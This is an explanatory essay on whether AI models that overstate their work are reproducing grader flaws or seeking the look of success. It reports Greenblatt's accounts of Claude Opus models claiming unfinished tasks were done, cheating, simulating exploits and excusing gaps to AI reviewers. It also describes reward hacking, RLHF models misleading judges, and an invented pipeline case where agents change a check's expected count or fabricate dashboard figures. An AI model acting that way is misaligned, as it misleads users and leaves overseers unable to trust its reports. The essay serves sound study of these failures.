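# Appearance-seeking or proxy error: criteria for attributing a learned disposition to an AI model

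## Background: equal training scores, different things learned

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build their language models in stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing and code. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning can write software, run experiments and report on what they have done.

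An AI model's report sometimes makes its work sound better than it is. One explanation is that flaws in the scoring taught the model particular bad habits. Another is that the model learned more generally to produce whatever will look like success to whoever judges the work. The two are hard to tell apart because of how the scoring works.

### Training on a grader

The score comes from a grader. For code, this is often a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. For work that no program can check, the grader may be a person, another AI model that follows a list of criteria, or a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Developers want working software or a correct analysis, but the grader measures a proxy, or stand-in, such as passed tests or a rater's approval. The proxy usually rises and falls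 with what developers want, but not always.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a coding agent whose reward on each attempt is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a task has ten tests, one of which wrongly requires an incorrect answer. An agent that writes correct code passes nine. One that also adds a line to satisfy the faulty test passes all ten, and if it writes the kind of confident explanation that the reward model rates highly, it raises that score too. Training favours the second agent. Its behaviour is called reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, whatever the motive.

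A model won't necessarily hack whenever it can. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that many models probably finish training without learning some hacks that would have raised their scores, because they never happened to try them, and that much of the behaviour from pretraining survives.

### What the scores leave open

Reinforcement learning operates on behaviour. If a robot earns reward for reaching for trash, training strengthens the circuitry that makes it reach when trash is in view. Training would equally strengthen circuitry that made the robot reach for trash to impress an onlooker, provided the reaching was the same. Let R(x, y) be the score for output y on task x. If two models give the same y for every x in training, their scores are identical, and no adjustment that depends only on R can favour one over the other. Their outputs may differ a great deal on tasks outside the training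 distribution (the range of tasks and circumstances the model met in training), and the scores contain no information about how they would differ.

So a good training record fits several quite different models. One might aim at reward itself. Another might have some long-term aim and treat high scores as a means to it. A third might run on what Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, a patchwork of narrower aims and habits that each raise the score on some kind of training task. All of them would exploit the faulty test. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds a model that seeks apparent success to the candidates and explains why it is worth distinguishing them. A capable system that seeks reward itself will look for new ways to get it as they become available, whereas a patchwork tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to pursue strategies without precedent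 there. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares two more similar kinds of system, those that seek reward for each single action and those that seek it over a whole task. Their typical behaviour is the same, but the single-action kind might be less likely to try to take control from people.

For Mallen and Shlegeris, attributing a motivation to a model is a way of predicting its outputs from its inputs. Saying that a model "seeks" or "believes" something in this sense doesn't imply that it has an inner life, or that some part of the network corresponds to the motivation. They count even "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" as a motivation.

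Theory can only partly predict which of these models training will tend to produce. A patchwork of habits does badly whenever training introduces a new kind of task for which the model has no habit yet, even though it could work out what would score well. Each such occasion strengthens the more general pattern of working out what will score well, much as language models come to learn general regularities of text instead of memorising passages. But a developer may use only a handful of graders, in which case one habit per grader could be enough. Habits are also faster than reasoning afresh about what will score. Judging which kind of model training has produced therefore depends on how varied the training was, which outsiders mostly don't know, and on evidence about how the model behaves.

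### Greenblatt's account of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Much of the recent argument starts from Ryan Greenblatt's experience using two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, for large programming and research jobs. He wrote about it in April 2026 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On big tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then said it had finished. When he gave it a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. It tended to skip the trickier parts, where completion isn't immediately apparent. Its reports were long lists of things done, sometimes with check marks, which implied a complete job but gave little information about it.

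In one of his cases, he wanted Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could do other work while waiting for a slow step, and to make it interruptible at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program calling the old ones. It built none of the interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests still passed, but only because the code they exercised hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. On another occasion, a model ran a script to set up some new machines and reported that the task was done, even though the script had printed errors showing that it had failed.

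Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often, but Greenblatt saw it cheat much more, and on some kinds of task it cheated well over half the time. Models that were supposed to build a full software exploit would sometimes simulate parts of the attack and present the mostly simulated result as a success. In another project, several runs were trying to raise the same number, and he told a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. The model didn't clearly flag that one approach was brazen cheating, though it acknowledged this at once when he asked. He qualifies the comparison between the two models because his work had shifted towards tasks that invite cheating at about the time Opus 4.6 came out. He reports that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way.

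He calls the pattern "relatively general apparent-success-seeking", or appearance-seeking for short: the model seeks to appear to have performed well, in many domains and possibly at the expense of other objectives. He offers the idea speculatively. Much of the behaviour, perhaps most of it, may come from a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, rather than from a single notion of apparent success. He sees no coherent misaligned goal or intentional sabotage, and suspects something more like drives and rationalisation than active planning. Some of the failures may be due to lack of ability. For the asynchronous conversion, he suggests causes specific to that task. Training had probably penalised models for editing existing tests, since that is a common hack, and for making tests fail. Leaving the old code in place avoided both.

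These hedges matter because the local causes and the general tendency would produce much the same transcript. Greenblatt is also describing mostly his own experience, though he took other people's impressions into account. His usage is unusual in that he runs agents unattended for long stretches on very difficult work that is hard to check. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to meet these problems much less. Days after the essay, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which one commenter found better at finishing entire tasks.

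Greenblatt mainly blames the way graders reward work that is hard to check. A curator's notice in the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives the argument. Training can favor one strategy over another only to the extent that the grader can tell their outputs apart. On hard-to-check tasks, the grader can't tell looking successful from being successful, so both earn the same reward. Looking successful is easier, so training will end up with models that are trying to look successful. The argument is persuasive until this last step. It gives a good reason to expect work that looks better than it is, but its premises don't rule out that a patchwork of habits could produce such work too.

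### Heuristics or something more general?

Critics focus on roughly this gap. In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI laboratory accepted the observations and came away thinking such behaviour was more common than they had previously believed, but attributed it to "learned heuristics". On this view, the models follow simple rules that happen to misrepresent their work, and they don't do so strategically or persistently. The employee added that, as far as anyone can see, current systems don't do worse things such as modelling the training process and acting to score well in it, or scheming against oversight, and that they generally admit a mistake when asked directly. The employee considered the remaining problem "less scary", easier to detect and mostly a matter of lost usefulness, and complained that some people stretch definitions until bad heuristics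 count as one of the coherent kinds of misalignment.

Greenblatt replied that he agreed with much of this but had some reservations. He thought some OpenAI models had reasoned fairly consistently, if not always competently, about the grader and how to score well with it. He had seen the two Opus models do things that made their mistakes less visible. He suspected this was partly intentional, but he wouldn't call any of it a serious cover-up. He and the employee also discussed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. In rare cases, early versions of it had actively tried to conceal mistakes, and the employee believed the final version no longer did.

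The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a similar case with a sharper test in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026). A "reward-instilled reflex" stays the same whatever the model learns during a conversation, while "flexible reward-pursuit" adapts. The behaviors Greenblatt complains about look like reflexes by this test. It is easy to get Opus to recognize that a user dislikes overselling, but nearly impossible to get it to stop. This is decent evidence that the model isn't trying to please the user in front of it. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the model aims to please the kind of judge it encountered in training and is indifferent to the actual user, which nostalgebraist mentions and rejects. One commenter doubted that the distinction would hold at all, because more varied training would probably make the reflexes more sophisticated and more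 responsive to circumstances.

### Four agents and one data pipeline

An invented case shows how the possibilities differ. A retailer's data pipeline collects sales records from its regional offices every night and loads them into one table. Since one office changed its date format, the pipeline has silently dropped most of that office's records. A manager asks an AI agent to find the fault, repair it, reload the past month's records and confirm that the totals match the offices' own books. Four agents that earned equal scores in training attempt the job in turn. All four report success, but every repair has failed.

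The mistaken agent believes it is done. It changed the date setting, ran the pipeline, saw no error message and concluded that the records had arrived. It doesn't know that this pipeline drops records without reporting an error.

The feature-copying agent sends a long summary with a tick beside each of the manager's instructions. During training, graders gave higher marks to summaries like this, and the agent now writes them whether or not it has carried out each instruction.

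The trick-using agent has learned several exploits. The pipeline includes a check that compares the number of loaded records with an expected number in a settings file. Changing the expected number has worked in training. The agent changes it, and the check passes.

The appearance-seeking agent works out what the manager will look at. She reads a dashboard of monthly totals, so it fills in the missing office's figures with plausible ones from earlier months, and the dashboard looks right. If she usually read the error log instead, it would tidy the log.

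| Agent | Behaviour on a new kind of task | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Errs where its knowledge runs out, including in ways that make its work look worse | Better skills and information, and practice in verifying results |
| Feature-copying | Writes the same ticked-off summary, even for a reader who dislikes it | Stop rewarding the format and retrain |
| Trick-using | Cheats where an exploit it knows fits, and otherwise does the work or visibly fails | Close the exploits and penalise their use |
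| Appearance-seeking | Finds a new way to look successful, suited to the new checker | Make real success the thing that pays across many kinds of task |

A real model can be a mixture, and Greenblatt's hypothesis describes one that combines some appearance-seeking with assorted heuristics. The proportions still matter in practice. If a developer mistakes an appearance-seeking model for a trick-using one and closes the known exploits, measured cheating falls, but the model keeps making its work look successful in ways the developer isn't measuring. The opposite mistake is wasteful, because the developer might rebuild a whole training programme to fix an agent that had only misread a date format.

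The difference matters most where work is hardest to check. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the main near-term danger from systems that aim at whatever training selected for is in AI development, because such systems try to perform well only in ways that someone can check. On a safety research project, a feature-copying agent would produce tiresome reports, while an appearance-seeking agent would fit its research to what reviewers can notice. The example of the manager's dashboard suggests how that might happen, since she would have had no reason to open the table.

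## Ordinary proxy error and how much it explains

Proxy error is a mismatch between what a grader measures and what developers want, which training passes on to the model as particular faulty behaviours. Let V*(x, y) be the score that output y on task x deserves, and V(x, y) the score the grader gives it. If a model acquired a fault because V rewarded it where V* would not have, proxy error explains that fault. This explanation requires only a flawed grader and ordinary training, which nearly every developer has. Proxy error is therefore the sensible default, and attributing anything more to the model should require evidence that proxy error can't explain.

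Ordinary proxy error, the default explanation, can account for behaviour that looks devious. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe a system that was trained on human ratings to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, where it looked as if it was grasping the ball, and the raters gave it high marks. That reward is enough to explain why training produced the behaviour, without supposing that the system was trying to fool the raters.

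### Noise and bias

A training signal can be wrong because the grader is noisy or systematically biased. Even if the grader scores every training task correctly, the model can learn an unintended target that earns the same scores.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call errors random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, a checker makes random errors if it rejects one correct answer in five, whatever the answer looks like. Systematic errors depend on the task and the answer, as when a checker accepts anything that contains a certain word. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, points out that a model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. The review calls a wrongly accepted answer exploitable when the model can produce the trigger often enough for training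 to reinforce it.

Egashira and colleagues trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in the checker to see what each kind did. Moderate random noise slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models dropped the format and went on improving. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, the models soon got credit for almost everything they wrote, and improvement stalled. It also stalled when the checker accepted anything containing "Certainly", and when the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which of these would happen.

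The "python" models learned to write Python-like code followed by an output block containing an arbitrary number, rather than only adding the word to an otherwise normal solution. Someone who read only the transcript would see a model inventing the results of a program it had never run, and might well conclude that it had learned to deceive, when the cause was a checker that looked for one word.

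### How a biased proxy turns bad

With a reward model, the damage builds up gradually. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in an artificial setting in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated a large "gold" reward model's judgments as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised answers against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept.

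As a measure of how far optimisation had moved the output away from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimised outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. Their distance d is its square root. If R(d) is the gain in true reward, the curves that fitted best were

- for best-of-n sampling, R(d) = d(a − b·d)
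- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend partly on the size of the proxy model. Roughly, a describes how fast true reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise.

The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2b·d, so true reward peaks at d = a/(2b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where true reward is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance d corresponds to a number of answers n.

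| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better than choosing from six, although the winner's proxy score is much higher. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d. (It can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.)

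Noise alone wouldn't produce the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true score and independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then an answer with proxy score s has an expected true score of s × Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)). If the variances are equal, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true score of 2. A higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy will keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps.

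Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models to measure how proxies improve with more data. The highest true reward achievable with a proxy grew with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The relationship held even when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. More ratings of the same kind therefore improve a proxy slowly, at least where another reward model stands in for the true reward.

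### A correct reward and the wrong target

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth ten points, and nothing else scores. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, as skilfully as before.

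The reward had been correct throughout. But in the training levels, going right earned the same reward as going for the coin and was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new circumstances but appears to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. Even in a game this simple, they needed further experiments to show that the agent was heading right and not looking for the wall beside the coin.

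More varied training made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, even when only 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without reward information.

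The same thing could happen with checked work. If a grader never makes a mistake, satisfying the grader and doing the job properly always earn the same score, so a model could learn either. If it learned to satisfy graders, it would tend to seek the appearance of success even though no grader had ever rewarded a false appearance. Fixing grading errors wouldn't prevent this, because there would be none. Training would have to include tasks where the check the model expects differs from the one that decides its score, such as a coding task with hidden tests.

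### A fact about the measure and a fact about the model

Proxy error in a measure can cause a model to learn a disposition, so asking which of the two is present is a poor question. Showing that a grader was faulty doesn't show that the model learned nothing general from it. An inflated score also doesn't show that the model learned anything. In best-of-n sampling, the selected answers increasingly look better than they are as n grows, but this comes entirely from the selection, since the model's weights never change.

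In the data-pipeline example, the trick-using agent has learned its graders' particular mistakes, while the appearance-seeking agent has learned to work out what its current judge will accept. Proxy error could have caused either result, but the two agents would behave differently with a grader that had a new weakness.

Gao and colleagues saw little sign of a general skill at exploiting graders. A model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion, as measured by the gap between proxy and true scores. This suggests that the amount of exploitation depended much more on the proxy's flaws than on the model's ability. But they compared only two sizes and thought neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy actively. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that were.

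### People who approved wrong answers

An experiment with human judges shows how hard it is to distinguish appearance-seeking from proxy error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) examined whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models to win people's approval, makes the models better at convincing people of wrong answers.

On one task, a model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. On the other task, a model wrote programs. A pilot study had found that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.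 They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write and run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

After training, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The share of wrong outputs that they judged correct rose sharply.

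| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and false approvals rose much less, so the imperfect reward seems to have been responsible. That doesn't show what the models learned, because both explanations, appearance-seeking and proxy error, begin with an imperfect reward.

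Some of the results seem to reflect a general skill at appearing correct. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a judge had written, even though those tests weren't used in training. Wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the judges had to rely on their tests. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

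Proxy error fits the results just as well. The researchers had designed the programming reward to resemble what the judges did. A program that handles only simple inputs will pass the two easiest tests and most other simple tests, whoever writes them. The judges' tests were new to the model, but they had the same weakness as the training reward. Likewise, if a reward model gives credit for quotations and statistics, a model can learn to supply them without learning more broadly what persuades people.

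In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll question the experiment itself, reporting problems in its code. The reward models for the question-answering task never received the passage. The model in training received only a short opening excerpt, which didn't contain enough to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to sound correct. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tried this with only one of the two reward models and didn't repeat the human study.

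*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* attributes the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy slipped, entirely to the missing text. Its control run does not fit that explanation well, because with the newer model and the text still missing, the pattern disappeared while accuracy stayed near chance. In a reply printed in the forum version, the original researchers say that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check long references either. They stand by their description of the deception as unintended, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

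Given this criticism, the size of the increase is a poor guide to what normal training does. The criticism also strengthens the proxy-error interpretation a little. The programming model could write at most 384 tokens (pieces of words), and Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have favoured dense code. If so, the unreadable programs, which looked most like concealment, may have resulted from an ordinary length limit.

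### What proxy error alone predicts

If a model has learned only its graders' particular mistakes, its faults should match those mistakes and appear in situations like those where training rewarded them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested something close to this on a public set of programming tasks with about three tests each. A later project had written about a hundred further tests per task. Before training, Zhang sampled programs from a small model and estimated how leaky each task's original tests were by counting the programs that passed them but failed the further ones. Zhang then trained the model for 400 steps with the original tests as the reward.

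The rewarded programs that failed the further tests were concentrated in the tasks the estimate had picked out, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean exactly the same order). When Zhang audited these programs, about half were wrong, and the rest had failed because of quirks in the tests. Their share of the output was already at its long-run level in the first training steps. Untrained models wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang tentatively concludes that training selected errors the model was already making and didn't teach it to exploit the tests.

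In this case ordinary proxy error explains nearly everything, and there's no reason to attribute a disposition to the model. But Zhang used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks, and cites other work in which models exploited their graders more as training went on. The result is little evidence about large models that spend hours on a project.

The default also predicts where faults should be missing. If the programming model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had learned only to satisfy simple tests, judges who used large or awkward inputs should have caught its mistakes. The experiment couldn't show this because all the judges worked under the same conditions. The default also predicts that some faults will persist even when they make the work look worse. Gao and colleagues mention optimised models that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short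 ones. One would expect this of a model that had learned to produce length rather than to please its readers.

Whether proxy error can be tested as an explanation depends on how narrowly the grader's mistake is described. "It accepts a program that fails on negative numbers" gives a narrow prediction that is easy to refute. But every misleading report fits "it rewards whatever looks finished", so under that description proxy error predicts nothing different from a general tendency to seek the look of success. The description also has to come before the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Zhang could describe the mistake in advance because the tests were public, but people outside the companies rarely know how commercial models were graded. Greenblatt suggested that penalties for editing or breaking tests might have led Opus 4.5 to leave the old code in place, which is a plausible proxy-error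 explanation, but he offered it after the event. To test it, someone with access to the graders would have to find out whether those penalties existed, and then predict another task on which they would lead to the same half-finished work.

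## What a disposition to seek the look of success would be

The rival explanation to proxy error, that a model seeks the look of success, needs an equally narrow description. If it means only that the model's work often looks better than it is, it repeats the observation it is supposed to explain. To be an explanation, it has to imply something about how the model will behave on tasks it hasn't met. What it implies depends on what counts as having a disposition, whether seeking a thing requires some idea of it, and what exactly the look of success is.

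### Having a disposition

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Calling it fragile is a claim about what would happen if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the plainest version of this idea the simple conditional analysis. In slightly different words, it is:

- An object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C obtained.

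For a model, C might be that a user sets a task whose result is hard to check, and M might be that the model reports success whether or not it has succeeded. A model could have this disposition before anyone gave it such a task.

Philosophers usually hold that the analysis fails as it stands. C. B. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, attached to a dead electrical wire. Whenever a conductor is about to touch the wire, the device makes the wire live. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, even though it is dead. In reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead at the first touch. David Lewis (1997) points out in *Finkish Dispositions* that a fast circuit-breaker does roughly the same thing. A fink is something that changes whether an object has a disposition just when the circumstances for showing it arise.

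A model could have a fink too. Suppose a company's model tends to overstate its results, but whenever a hard-to-check task arrives, the company's software attaches a small set of extra weights that removes the tendency. The model would report honestly on every such task, even though the stored model still tends to overstate. The opposite can happen in an audit. If the auditor's procedure keeps training an honest model during the test and rewards whatever passes, the model may be overstating by the hundredth task, and the auditor will find a tendency that the audit created.

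A mask blocks a disposition's effect but leaves the disposition in place. A glass in thick packing is still fragile, though it wouldn't break if someone struck it. Alexander Bird (2004) calls masks antidotes, after the substances that stop a poison from killing. For a model, the mask might be software that runs hidden tests on everything the model hands in and returns the work until it passes. Users would see only finished jobs, but the model would still be disposed to call an unfinished one complete.

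A mimic makes an object behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but when someone strikes it, the Hater of Styrofoam hears the distinctive sound and comes and tears the dish apart. Likewise, a model might write honest reports that list every failure, while a second program condenses them to two lines and drops the failures. The user would repeatedly get misleading reports even though the model was honest.

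These cases are more common with models than with glasses, because people mostly use models through software that adds instructions, filters and tools. Someone who tests only the finished product can't tell whether a tendency is masked or absent.

Lewis repairs the analysis by looking for a cause inside the object. Slightly simplified, his version is:

- x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause x to give r.

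He adds that B must include all of x's own properties that help cause the response. Otherwise, a property that x acquired only during the test could be part of the cause. For a language model, B would be something about its weights. Whether the model in storage is an overstater depends on what those weights would do without the add-on. The honest model in the audit had no suitable B when the audit began, so it lacked the disposition then.

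The repair also helps identify whose disposition it is. Lewis describes Willie, a weak pacifist with a very big brother who is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who bothers Willie gets hurt, but the disposition to hurt them is his brother's. Similarly, the tendency to mislead in the condensed reports belongs to the second program, or to the product as a whole, so retraining the model wouldn't help.

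Lewis deals with masks and mimics by describing the circumstances and the response more exactly. A poison kills if someone swallows it without its antidote. An overstating model itself writes a false report when no other program rewrites the report or sends the work back. Adding such conditions can make a claim empty, a risk the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses using the example of a glass. "It would break if struck, other things being equal" can come to mean only "it would break unless it didn't", which is true of everything. "This model exaggerates unless something stops it" is equally empty if anything can count as stopping it. Whoever makes the claim should list the filters, instructions and monitors that count as interference before seeing the results. If they add another each time the model turns out to be honest, no result could refute the claim.

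Interference from inside the model is more contentious. Suppose later training gives a model a habit of double-checking its claims, and this habit suppresses its tendency to overstate in every case anyone has examined. On Lewis's account, the model can have both dispositions, as a glass might be disposed to break when struck and also, because of another of its properties, disposed not to. The philosopher Sungho Choi disagrees, and holds that a glass with such a built-in safeguard isn't fragile. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reject a similar move for people who follow rules. They argue that an agent's other dispositions can't count as merely masking the rule-following one when some of them are fairly permanent and intrinsic to the agent.

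The appeal to permanence is weak for models, because a developer can always train the weights further. If a little training on unrelated material brings the overstating back, it is useful to say that the model had the tendency all along. If nothing brings it back, Choi's verdict seems better.

Dispositions also come in degrees. A language model's output is partly random, so the same task can produce an honest report on one attempt and a misleading one on the next. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's account fits this variation better than a yes-or-no conditional does. They hold that an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the specific cases that fall under C. The standard objection is that nobody knows how to count or weight the cases.

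A similar objection applies to testing. Suppose one model overstates its results in 30% of coding tasks and 30% of research tasks, and another does so in 60% of coding tasks and never in research. On an even mixture, both score 30%. If nine tasks in ten are coding tasks, the second model scores 54%. Readers therefore learn little from a percentage unless they know the mixture of tasks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs. They suggest that in ordinary chat a model might rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users, and that it might reason about graders only on tasks that resemble its training.

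### From a habit to a goal

The two models with the same average also differ in kind. Many philosophers think that some dispositions are "multi-track", which means that one disposition covers many pairs of circumstance and response. A fragile thing may break when someone strikes, twists or shakes it. An electron's charge disposes it to be subject to a different force at every distance from another charge, and a single law gives the force even at distances nobody has tested. A table of measured forces would agree with the law at every measured distance but would not give the force at any other.

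A set of tricks resembles the table, and a general disposition resembles the law. Both lie on a scale that runs from a single habit to an explicitly represented goal. The data pipeline example shows the difference between the tricks and the disposition if, after the failed repair, the manager announces that she will phone the agent and ask questions this time instead of reading a report.

| Position on the scale | What the model has learned | What it does when the manager phones |
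|---|---|---|
| Single habit | One response to one kind of cue | Recites its ticked-off list, whatever she asks |
| Set of tricks | Several responses, each with its own cue | Changes the expected number again, but has no trick for her questions and admits that figures are missing |
| General disposition | Responses that fit one description, including responses to new cues | Gives the kind of fluent, reassuring answers that usually satisfy managers |
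| Represented goal | To estimate what this judge will accept and choose accordingly | Works out that she will ask about the missing office and prepares figures for it |

The feature-copying agent has a single habit, and the trick-using agent has a set of tricks. The appearance-seeking agent has at least a general disposition, and it probably belongs at the far end of the scale because it worked out that the manager reads the dashboard. The mistaken agent isn't on the scale, because its wrong answers to her questions are sincere and have nothing to do with how the work looks.

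The divisions are vague, because a thousand tricks with overlapping cues would cover almost any ordinary task, and only an unusual request would expose the gaps between them. Greenblatt's hypothesis lies somewhere between a set of tricks and a general disposition. *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, draws a similar line. It counts "hardcode the answer to erroneous test-cases" as a rote pattern and leaves models driven by such patterns out of its analysis. It argues that these models are probably less dangerous because they are less ambitious and are coherent only in familiar circumstances.

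### Whether seeking requires an idea of the judge

Højmark and colleagues set the stricter standard, calling a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader, the reward signal or the process of oversight, and its beliefs about them guide its behaviour. The model may seek reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Greenblatt sets no such condition, since he allows for a patchwork of motivations.

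One reason for the stricter standard is that "seek" would otherwise cover too much. It would apply even to a model that always writes summaries with every item ticked off, no matter who is reading. The standard also suggests a test. Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

Requiring a model to represent the grader can be too strict, though, if that means thinking about the grader each time. *Fitness-Seekers* notes that a model could do most of the relevant reasoning once and reuse the results. It would only have to behave as though it wanted the thing in question. Similarly, an experienced salesman can know what will reassure a customer without a theory of that particular customer, and can still harm him by selling him a bad car.

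Appearance-seeking is a disposition to produce whatever will look like success *to whoever judges the work*, so the output has to change with what the judge would take for success. Something in the model must therefore carry information about the judge and affect the output. That may be much less than a thought the model could put into words, but a fixed habit doesn't have it. Greenblatt's patchwork would count as appearance-seeking to the extent that its output varies with the judge in this way.

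Some of what he saw suggests that it does. In his essay for Redwood Research, he reports that when another AI reviewed the work and pointed out a missing part, the models often made excuses. They said that the part was future work or a documented limitation, or cited time constraints that didn't exist, and these excuses often satisfied AI reviewers. The models were much more responsive when a human user even hinted that something should be done. So their behaviour depended on who was judging. But the rule "do what the user wants and argue with everyone else" would have the same effect, and ordinary training to follow users' instructions could easily teach it.

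The models readily admitted unfinished work when Greenblatt asked, so information about it was evidently present in the models, or at least easy to recover from the transcript. He leaves open whether a model had ready access to that information while writing its report.

### Being shaped by reward without pursuing it

It is tempting to skip all this and say that a model trained on reward must want reward, or whatever gets it. Højmark and colleagues don't accept that inference. They cite Alex Turner for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward. The argument for this, which dates from 2022, has three premises:

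1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded behaviour, so that they become more likely in similar situations.
2. It can strengthen only computations that actually took place. It doesn't automatically add thoughts about reward.
3. In the robot that earned reward for reaching for trash, those computations were mostly about trash.

It follows that training mostly strengthens ways of dealing with trash, and that a pursuit of reward would need some further explanation.

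Selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that aim at reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet doing so is not people's main aim. Selection for reward also selects equally for anything that always goes with reward, as running to the right did in CoinRun's training levels. On this argument, an agent that already cared about tidying would also have a reason not to seize control of its own reward, because it could foresee that doing so would turn it into an agent that no longer tidied.

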